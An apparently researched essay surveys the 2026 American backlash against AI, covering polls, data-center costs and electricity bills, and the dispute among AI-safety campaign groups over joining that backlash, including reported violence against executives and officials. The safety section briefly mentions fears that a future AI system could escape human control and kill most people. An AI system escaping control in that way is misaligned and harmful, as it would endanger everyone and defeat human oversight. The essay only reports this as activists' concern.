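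Huang goes further. He told CBS in September that those who issue the warnings must have "ulterior reasons" and really want relief from existing laws (Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*). Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. Huang also has a financial interest, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

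Even if the warnings created the fear, they could still be true. When a factory owner announces that the boiler may explode, the announcement frightens the neighbours, but they would be no safer if the owner had kept quiet. In a criticism of rival labs, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta writes that he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future" (Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*). The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, put almost the same question to the whole industry after the November elections, and concluded that people object to the future the companies describe, however the companies word it.

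### What people say about their own lives

The most favourable recent survey for the industry comes from Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public wants from companies, and the polling firm Harris. They surveyed about 1,000 American adults in October 2026. When asked how AI had affected them so far, respondents gave more positive answers than negative ones, by 42 percentage points, but negative answers led by 9 points on AI's effect on the environment.

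This is compatible with Pew's finding that only 9% of Americans are more excited than concerned, since people can be satisfied with AI so far and still worry about its future. Pew asks how people feel about the growing use of AI, which invites them to think about where it is heading, while Just Capital asked respondents to judge what had already happened to them.

Answers also depend on whether a question is about the respondent or the country. In the ABC poll, 42% said AI was good for society and 57% said it was bad, while 50% called it good for them personally and 49% bad. The balance was 16 points better when the question was about people's own lives. Gottfried and colleagues found an improvement of the same size in Pew's February survey, which asked about the next twenty years, but the balance in both polls was far below +42.

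How the pollsters find respondents probably explains some of the remaining difference. Harris recruits from people who have signed up to take surveys online. Pew and Ipsos also collect most of their answers online, but they invite people from randomly chosen addresses and help those without internet access to take part. Pollsters can weight a volunteer sample to have the right share of old people or people without degrees, but it is much harder to correct for volunteers who are unusually comfortable with technology.

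Just Capital's January survey also found that 66% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years (*New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting*, 2026). Only 16% told Pew they expected a positive effect, though Pew asked about a twenty-year period and offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer.

However, volunteers in surveys do not always view AI favorably. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 volunteers in summer 2026. Half were worried about AI, and the share who said they were angry about it had risen from 19% to 30% since late 2024.

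The claim that people's experience of AI is better than their opinion of it therefore holds up in a modest form. Many more Americans think AI is bad for the country than can point to harm in their own lives. But strong feelings in the ABC poll were mostly negative, with 15% calling AI extremely bad for them and 3% extremely good, and people who benefit only mildly rarely go to council meetings.

People who have had a good experience with a product can still object to its maker's decisions. Even among the favorable respondents Just Capital surveyed, the public and company leaders disagree about who should get the profits from AI. *New Research Shows American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026) reports that 63% of the public wanted companies to reinvest those profits in their workers, while the leaders preferred research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders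 (54%).

### Rising use

People's behaviour may be better evidence than their stated opinions of AI. A defender of the industry can argue that few people keep using something that makes their lives worse. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Tech Trenches, a software manager's blog, cites Gallup figures showing that 15% of American workers used AI every day in 2026, up from 4% in 2023.

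Critics reply that much of this use is not a free choice. Krugman points out that some employers require workers to use AI and that Google added it to its search engine with no way to turn it off. The pressure at work appears considerable, since 44% of employed adults in the Rutgers figures use AI for work and 31% say their job requires it. If everyone who says this does use AI for work, about seven in ten workers who use it are required to. But 68% of adults use AI for personal purposes, and pressure explains much less of that use.

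Regular use of AI does little to reduce worry about it. Among people who use it daily, 48% are worried about it, compared with 50% of people overall. Americans also distinguish between using AI and letting it decide. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make a final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

Better performance might not change that. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 81% of respondents said they would want a human doctor involved in their care even if an AI system had proved more reliable (HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*).

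### The gap between experts and the public

Expert opinion might settle whether the hostility is mistaken, if experience does not. The comparison that defenders of AI cite most is in Stanford HAI's annual review of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that 73% of AI experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) reports that the gap over the economy was almost as wide, at 69% to 21%.

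These figures come from a 2024 Pew survey of 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults, as Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently*. Their age does not obviously weaken the industry's case, because AI models have improved enormously since then, and people who worked on them in 2024 had better reasons than most to expect that improvement.

But knowing what a model will be able to do doesn't tell you who will benefit. An engineer may correctly predict that software will do half of an accountant's work, yet know no better than anyone else whether the accountant will get a raise or be dismissed. The engineer is also more likely to benefit than the accountant. Tech Trenches contrasts people who have equity with people who have "a cardboard box under their desk".

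Just Capital's January survey offers a rough way to separate the effects of technical knowledge and financial interest on optimism about AI. It included 100 institutional investors and analysts, who presumably understand AI models less well than the people who build them. Of these, 94% expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, compared with around 90% of corporate leaders and 66% of the public. So a group that stands to make money from AI can be very optimistic about it without special technical knowledge. The samples are too small, and the groups differ in too many other ways, to show that money is the reason.

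Experts also have concerns about AI. Rossi reports that the gap between their views and the public's narrows on trust and social cohesion, where experts are pessimistic too. In the same Pew survey, more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Anyone who wants the public to defer to AI researchers about jobs also has to explain why it should ignore what many of them said about extinction in the survey Alexander cites.

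### The deficit model and the sheep farmers of Cumbria

Companies have responded to the backlash partly by spending money on elections and on towns that host data centers, but they usually try to explain AI better. Lehane says OpenAI must do "a much better job" of telling people why AI will be good for them and their families. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, mocks executives for treating the backlash as a messaging problem. Social scientists call the belief behind such efforts the deficit model, which holds that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, so experts can win them over by supplying it.

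The best-known challenge to the deficit model comes from a study of sheep farmers. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government banned farmers in the affected area from moving sheep or sending them to slaughter, and said the ban would last about three weeks. Its scientists expected the caesium to bind to the soil, as it does in clay, so that grass could no longer take it up. But in Cumbria's acid, peaty soil the caesium stayed within reach of the roots, and the sheep went on eating it. The government extended the ban indefinitely and lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

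Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers and explained in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) why they had stopped believing the officials. One adviser suggested feeding the sheep on straw, which the farmers knew hill sheep would not eat. To test whether a mineral would lock up the caesium, researchers fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that animals used to open hills would do badly in pens, and the researchers eventually abandoned the experiment. Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where the authorities had played down a serious reactor fire in 1957.

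The farmers knew little about radioactive isotopes, but a better explanation of the physics would not have helped much. They were judging whether the officials admitted uncertainty, listened to people who knew the land and had told the truth before, and they were well placed to do so. Likewise, someone who cannot explain how a chatbot works may have good evidence about whether a company gave notice of its plans or kept its last promise.

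Recent polling also fits the deficit model poorly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 70% of Americans considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose in the latest poll, but only to about its 2023 level of 40%, so the national figures show neither growing hostility nor the growing acceptance the model predicts. Among adults under 30, however, hostility grew from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

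Self-rated knowledge, however, is a poor measure of actual knowledge. Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily AI users got 49% right, compared with an average of 48% for all respondents. A defender of the deficit model could say that the public has become more confident without becoming better informed, and that nobody has yet tried to inform it better.

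Wynne's study has limits too. The farmers were experts on sheep, and most opponents of AI have no comparable expertise about anything in dispute. The study shows that people who lack scientific knowledge can be reasonable in their distrust, but not how often they are. Some people do oppose AI because of a false belief, and only experiments can show how many would change their minds if someone corrected it.

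### Jobs and water

The complaint that AI is destroying jobs may be exaggerated. American employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the job cuts they announced between January and October 2026, about one in five, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited by the blog Tech Trenches. But total announced cuts were 44% lower than in the same months of 2025, and in October employers attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI. Tech Trenches suggests that AI may simply have been the reason that sounded best in a press release that spring. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is creating jobs and that there is no evidence of it destroying them.

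In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 69% of those in work were not especially worried about their own. Both answers could be right. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would be right to feel safe. The poll therefore supports the optimists less than it seems to, even though the answers look like a fear that people have picked up from the news. Layoff figures also miss people who were never hired, many of whom are young.

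Even The Algorithmic Bridge, which defends the backlash, calls the water issue "overwrought". Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, a small fraction of what the country's golf courses use. But a national total is a poor measure of the strain on a particular aquifer. Residents of Cerrillos were objecting to the groundwater one data center might take during a drought.

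### Whether resistance to new technology fades

Lehane compares today's worries to those that preceded earlier technological leaps. Zuckerberg writes that people have feared being left behind each time and have ended up more prosperous, healthier and freer. The scholar Calestous Juma collected many such cases in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), including coffee, margarine, tractors and mechanical refrigeration. Juma argued that people resist a new technology mostly because of the losses they expect from it, and seldom because it is new. If so, resistance should fade once the losses turn out to be smaller than people feared or someone compensates for them.

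Recorded music, another of Juma's cases, shows how compensation can work. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, because records were replacing live bands on the radio and in dance halls. The largest companies held out until 1944, when they agreed to pay into a fund for musicians. Recorded music did become universally accepted, but only after the musicians had won better terms. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly argues that the owners of the American railroads deserved the public's fury, even though the railroads transformed the world. If AI follows this pattern, the hostility may pass because it wins concessions, rather than simply fading as some executives hope.

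Public resistance to a technology does not always fade, and lists of technologies that people came to accept leave out the cases where it lasted. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, about half a century after the protests against them began, and European farmers still grow very few genetically modified crops.

Americans did not greet other recent information technology with hostility either. Krugman cites a 1999 Pew survey in which Americans viewed computers and the internet very positively, and a 2015 survey in which 71% thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2022 that goodwill had disappeared. People began with enthusiasm and became hostile after years of use, while the industry now expects the reverse to happen with AI.

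Global surveys offer defenders of AI some encouragement. Axios cites Stanford data showing that the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. But the average on a similar question in Ipsos's 2026 survey was 55%, so the share is probably not rising steadily.

### The cost of delay

Mistaken opposition would also cause deaths if it delayed new treatments. The economist Alex Tabarrok has long argued that everyone can see the victims when a regulator approves a dangerous drug, but that people who die because a good drug was delayed lie in an "invisible graveyard". The same reasoning applies to AI. Zuckerberg writes that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, once hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and that AI should make this possible much sooner. If a treatment would save 50,000 lives a year, a backlash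 that delayed it by a year would lead to 50,000 deaths, and the victims wouldn't know that the delay was responsible.

How much harm this does depends on what the backlash delays. A rule that a person must review every dismissal does not delay any medicine, and a developer turned away by one town may build in another. A general slowdown could do more harm. Amodei wants one anyway, and says that progress "will still seem fast".

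There is less evidence so far of the promised growth. The New Republic cites a February 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 80% of companies using AI reported no effect on their productivity. Even so, the share of the public who expected AI to help the economy rose from 47% in autumn 2025 to 59% in summer 2026, according to Just Capital. Its chief executive, Martin Whittaker, thinks people still need convincing that they will share in the gains.

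Officials press the argument about China hardest. "Whoever wins AI, WINS," Trump posted in September, promising not to stifle its growth. Most Americans agree with part of this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from that month in which most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI altogether, but respondents did want to slow it down. The country can do that without losing its lead only if the lead is large enough or China slows down too.

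## The dispute among people who fear AI catastrophe over joining the backlash

Some people want to slow AI down mainly because they think a future system could kill most of humanity, either by escaping human control or by helping someone commit mass murder. Those who work on preventing this call their field AI safety. Since 2025 they have argued in public about whether to welcome the backlash against AI. It might seem to help their cause, since most Americans already think AI is advancing too quickly.

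People who fear AI catastrophe disagree about whether AI safety needs a mass movement or is better served by experts briefing officials in private. They also disagree about whether such a movement should join forces with people who are angry about data centers, lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. Some campaigners want a mass movement that stays entirely separate from the general anger at AI.

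### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In effect, they agreed that experts' approval alone would not be enough.

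A banner on *Holly Elmore*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of an American protest leader, fairly describes the coalition as "stunningly broad". Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

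In March 2026 faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations issued a declaration of "pro-human" principles that they had ratified in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *Statement of shared principles on AI*). People with such different politics have found it harder to run an organisation together than to sign a declaration.

### The organisations

Four American and international groups show how much the aims and methods differ.

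| Organisation | What it wants | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023 | A pause in developing more powerful general AI, eventually under a binding treaty | Legal protests, letters to politicians and training for volunteers in more than 15 countries |
| Stop AI, founded in California in 2024 | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can | Civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, for which police have arrested members |
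| Humans First, launched in the United States in March 2026 | Government approval of the most powerful models before release, and a halt to data centers | Rallies, open letters to President Trump and meetings with members of Congress |
| Alliance for Secure AI, founded in Washington in 2025 | A federal minimum standard that states may exceed, and limits on selling advanced chips to China | Advertising that gives different political audiences different messages, and lately a lawsuit |

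PauseAI is small. According to Da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), the group spent under $600,000 over three years, and its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

The Alliance for Secure AI looks the most conventional of the four. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, is a former Tea Party organiser who has run campaigns for Republican members of Congress. Yet the Alliance has made a drastic demand, through the courts instead of street protest. In November 2026 it and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others under California's unfair competition law, asking a court to freeze the development of new models.

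### The argument for mass pressure

Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who both work for PauseAI, argue in steps:

1. No company or country will stop alone, so only an agreement that binds all of them can end the race to build superintelligence.
2. Governments will sign such an agreement only if signing is politically safe.
3. Politicians judge what is safe by what voters visibly care about, so an expert who persuades them in private changes little.
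4. Companies lobby all the time, so worried voters have to organise if they want to count for anything.
5. A crisis may make a treaty possible for a few weeks, and by then it will be too late to start organising.

Da Rui and Fournes support the claim about politicians with a conversation with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because a politician who prefers to do nothing could say the same. They also concede that countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement, but reasonably reply that nobody stood to make as much money from cloning as from AI.

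PauseAI does not want an alliance with everyone who dislikes AI. Da Rui and Fournes worry about the "occasionally violence-infused ethos" of the wider anti-AI scene and about being seen as enemies of technology.

Other campaigners think PauseAI's approach will never attract enough people. The largest AI safety protest in American history, the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in March 2026, drew about 200 people, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. In a 2025 poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, claims to have raised $140 million.

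Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser who worked for Humans First at the time, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's power unless it allies itself with larger groups. McCoy regards job losses, surveillance and data centers as "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which is that a set of investors and executives want a great deal of power and answer to nobody. On this view, a mother whose child was harmed by a chatbot and a researcher who fears extinction can both object that a company risked other people's lives without asking them, so the alliance does not trick people with smaller worries.

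*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026), a post on a forum for effective altruists, adds that moderation has already failed. (Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff.) The post's example is SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have required the largest developers to write safety plans and pay for yearly audits. AI companies fought it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But a year later California did make safety plans compulsory, though not audits, and it did so without a mass movement. This weakens the example, because it shows that quiet lobbying can win something, though possibly not enough.

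*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) advises against opening with extinction when the audience is the public, though it reports that the campaign group ControlAI used the danger of extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back safety measures. The post also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. That should reassure people who think talk of extinction distracts from jobs and discrimination. The experiments did not test the opposite fear, held by opponents of a coalition, that talk of jobs and data centers will crowd out extinction.

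### The argument for staying out

Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), expects a safety movement to cling to an outdated demand or drift towards causes that win support more easily, such as hostility to big companies. He argues that people in movements gather behind a simple, fixed demand and treat any change to it as betrayal. But nobody yet knows which AI policies will work, and the useful ones change with the technology. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would no longer have a workable demand. Success is also hard to see, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits.

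Da Rui and Fournes answer that PauseAI would back a better policy than a pause if one appeared, and that its central office can take the PauseAI name away from any chapter that strays. That power would control the chapters, but it would not make thousands of people who joined to demand a pause turn up for something more complicated.

Leicht also worries that donor funding would hurt the movement's credibility. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a federal ban on state AI laws, and he thinks the popular opposition impressed senators because it looked spontaneous. If wealthy safety donors pay for a movement, the industry can dismiss it as "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign, and then dismiss real public support in the same way. Leicht would rather see small groups that speak for particular people on particular issues, such as artists on copyright.

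#### Humans First as a test

Humans First did almost exactly what Leicht had advised against. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, set the group up and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* (2026). It launched with a left wing under McCoy and a right wing under Amy Kremer, whom Steinhauser had recommended. Within weeks it became a conservative organisation with Kremer in charge. "The left and the right operate in completely different ways," she said in Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). McCoy has since left, as has Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped create the group and wanted it to stay nonpartisan.

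There was also an accusation of astroturfing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer.) Kremer says that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and will repay the loan, but declined to disclose its size.

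Leicht was right about the accusation. Transformer found that it circulated mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, but that it seems to have played a significant part in the group's decision to become purely conservative. Kremer describes the split as a practical matter of trust between activists and their own side. The accusation apparently mattered less to protesters. Most of the people the magazine's reporter interviewed at the July protest in Kenilworth knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and residents were angry regardless of the organisation's wealthy origins.

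Its shift towards data centers looks like the drift Leicht predicted. But in May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Many safety researchers want much the same thing, and they could hardly have recruited those signatories themselves. Humans in Control, a separate group founded in January 2026, wants an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI and is still trying to organise across party lines for the 2028 election.

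#### The wrong target

Andy Masley, a writer who fears advanced AI but spends much of his time correcting false claims about data centers, thinks the backlash is neutral to somewhat harmful for safety. He points out that when pollsters let residents explain their opposition in their own words, they hardly ever mention anything like a fear of losing control of AI. He adds that a developer who loses in one county usually finds another. The most dangerous abilities emerge on perhaps a dozen large campuses where labs train their leading models, and as far as Masley knows, no local campaign has blocked one of those. Local bans would then make chatbots slower and more expensive for the public while the labs kept training more powerful models.

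Masley worries more about the political harm, though he says he is less sure of it. A politician who bans data centers looks tough on AI and may see no need for a second, duller bill about the models themselves.

Masley also objects to winning allies with false statistics. The claim that AI may kill everyone is already hard to believe, and he argues that people who make it won't be believed if they have been caught exaggerating about water. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* replies that correcting such statistics sounds like contempt for the uneducated and does more harm than good. But it also says advocates should correct misconceptions, provided they acknowledge that the companies care little about the towns they build in. Masley doesn't want to shun people who believe the statistics either, so the disagreement is mostly about tone.

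### The Sanders moratorium

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez pushed people who fear AI catastrophe to take a position when they announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers across the country. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, justifies the pause by citing "the safety of humanity". The halt would last until Congress required government review of AI products before release. Congress would also have to protect jobs and electricity customers, give communities a veto, end subsidies and require union labour.

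Supporters of a coalition see that list as the bill's main attraction, because each group has a reason to want the others to succeed. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, calls it a "progressive policy grab bag". In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* (2026), Purser argues that bundling so many problems makes Congress less likely to solve any of them, and that builders would go abroad, as they went to Malaysia and Indonesia when Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019.

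*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post from the same month on the forum LessWrong, predicts that opponents will use the bill to portray all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism. According to the post, the ideal outcome is that the bill makes a pause respectable to discuss and then fails.

So far the issue has not become purely left-wing. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said the bill's sponsors were getting at "the real concern people have", and a pro-Trump group called the national protests that July. Masley thinks the backlash could help in only one case, a national moratorium with strict export controls. The bill comes close to that because it would restrict exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable rules, but hardly anyone expects it to pass.

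The allies also irritate each other. Understanding AI describes a safety advocate who complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" after a joint protest in London. In a North Carolina primary, a political fund led by a safety advocate backed the opponent of Sanders's candidate. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about AI and labour, said that Sanders's talk of extinction alienates some people on the labour left, who think companies exaggerate what AI can do. A coalition can survive such friction if its members agree on a bill, but it has more trouble if they disagree about whether AI is capable enough to be dangerous.

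### Violence and threats

One of Stop AI's leaders said that the group's co-founder, Sam Kirchner, punched him late in 2025 in a dispute over the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. The group feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack came, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence at the time, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025).

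On 10 April 2026 an incendiary attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco damaged a gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges. Court filings quote writings in which he warned of "impending extinction". His public defender blamed a mental health crisis and said that Moreno-Gama had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing.

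Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center, while his young son was there. The shooter left a note reading "No Data Centers". The New Republic reported later that month that police had made no arrests.

El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FBI official called the attack on Altman's home planned and targeted, and that the authorities spoke of treating it as domestic terrorism. The wider threat appears limited. The Soufan Center, a private security research organisation, found in *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) that explicit and credible threats made up only a fraction of the material opposing data centers, but warned that this could change.

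Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI, whose rules forbid members to break the law, said it "unequivocally condemns this attack". According to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), prominent safety advocates also condemned the attack, while many Instagram users made approving jokes about it.

Both sides can cite these events. Those who want AI safety advocates to stay out of the backlash can point out that a person accused of attempted murder had taken the advocates' warnings seriously. Transformer replies that decades of frightening climate campaigns have led to few attacks on oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The case of one defendant, who may be ill and has not yet been tried, cannot settle this disagreement. Careless language is easier to judge. The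 Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, because he had said on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant shutting AI down.

### How violence affects public support

Research on other movements mostly finds that violence reduces public support for them. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, largely because they could no longer identify with the protesters. In five of the six, they also became less sympathetic to the cause itself.

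The evidence from elections is more mixed. The political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties in the 1960s and found that nearby nonviolent civil rights protests raised the Democratic vote among white people, while violent ones lowered it, probably enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot, partly because the riot brought new voters to the polls. Riots that involve thousands of people may also affect opinion differently from an attack by one person.

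A movement's moderates can benefit from its extremists. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in two experiments that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain. The group made itself unpopular by blocking roads, but it drew attention to home insulation, and moderate groups then won policy changes. Blocking roads is much less extreme than arson, however, and Rogers also warned that violence can bring a whole movement down.

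The comparison helps moderates only if the public can tell them apart from the extremists. Leicht doubts that it can in AI safety, where few people have heard of any of the groups and many of the groups share the same donors. Organisations can help the public see the difference, and Stop AI made it unusually clear when it reported its own co-founder to the police.

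## What drives the opposition: costs, exclusion or misinformation

Residents and unions say AI imposes costs on them. Legal scholars such as Abiri say people object to having no say in the decisions, and many executives say the public is misinformed. These explanations call for different remedies. An electricity discount would not satisfy a resident who wanted a vote on a data center, and holding one would settle little if residents opposed the project because of a false rumour.

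More than one explanation can be true at once, even of the same person. But they predict different patterns, so researchers can test them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | People oppose AI more when it costs them more, in bills, water or jobs | Similar opposition among people who bear very different costs |
| Exclusion | People oppose a decision more when they had no say in it, even if it costs them the same | Similar opposition to open and secretive decisions |
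| Misinformation | People become less opposed when they learn the facts | Opposition that survives correct information |

### Opposition to a nearby data center

In March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

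In April, Gallup asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, with water and energy at 18% each. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, land and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic effects such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections were to AI itself.

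Opponents mostly cite costs, but their opposition varies little with how badly those costs would hurt them. Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition by income, although a higher electricity bill is harder on a poor household. Among people worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who were not worried. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, with 78% of worried people opposed and 52% of the rest.

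The Gallup poll is a poor test of exclusion because it asked about a hypothetical project, which no council had approved in secret. People evidently do not need a bad experience with a developer to dislike the idea of a data center. Exclusion may still help explain which opponents go on to sign petitions, sue or vote out a council.

### Electricity bills

In Heatmap Pro polls, the share of Americans who blame data centers for what they pay for power rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% in early summer 2026. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates*, which reports these figures, argues that the blame is misplaced. When Consumer Reports asked 2,146 adults in November 2025 what was raising their energy costs, 37% named data centers and AI, while 49% named utility companies' profits.

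Most of the evidence for the years up to 2024 suggests that data centers did not raise electricity rates. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. Rates can fall because much of what customers pay covers the fixed cost of wires and power stations. If the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer spreads that cost over more kilowatt-hours.

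A simple comparison of states could mislead, since developers may choose places where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore based their comparison on the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. This length helps predict where data centers were built, but it should not directly affect recent electricity prices after accounting for population and economic output. The link between planned highways and data center locations is fairly weak, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Two of the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its money from utilities.

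In New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University describes a study of household electricity bills in 24 states from 2014 to 2024, covering 2,277 data centers. Monthly bills were about $2.09 higher in ZIP codes with a data center, on an average of $164. When Garimella's team compared these ZIP codes only with places that had similar bills beforehand, the difference fell to 90 cents and was no longer statistically significant. Because utilities usually set one rate for a whole service territory, the team also compared territories and again found no significant effect.

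Other researchers found small increases. A Georgia Tech paper summarised in a document posted by WWALS (2026), a river conservation group, estimated that in counties that share their utility with few neighbours, residential rates rose by 3.6% after a data center arrived. Economists at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 42 utilities and put the increase between 2020 and 2025 at $1.70 per megawatt-hour. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* converts this to $1.70 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 4% of the rise in residential prices over the period.

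Since 2025, data centers have raised costs in some regions. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for the following year. Utility Dive reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in the last four auctions to data centers. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) points out that households can start paying for a data center before it is built, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts.

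In June 2025 a typical bill from the New Jersey utility PSE&G rose by $26.87 a month. State regulators called the auction "the main driver" of the increase but did not calculate how much of it data centers caused, according to Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*. Power station closures and changes to the auction rules also pushed up the auction price.

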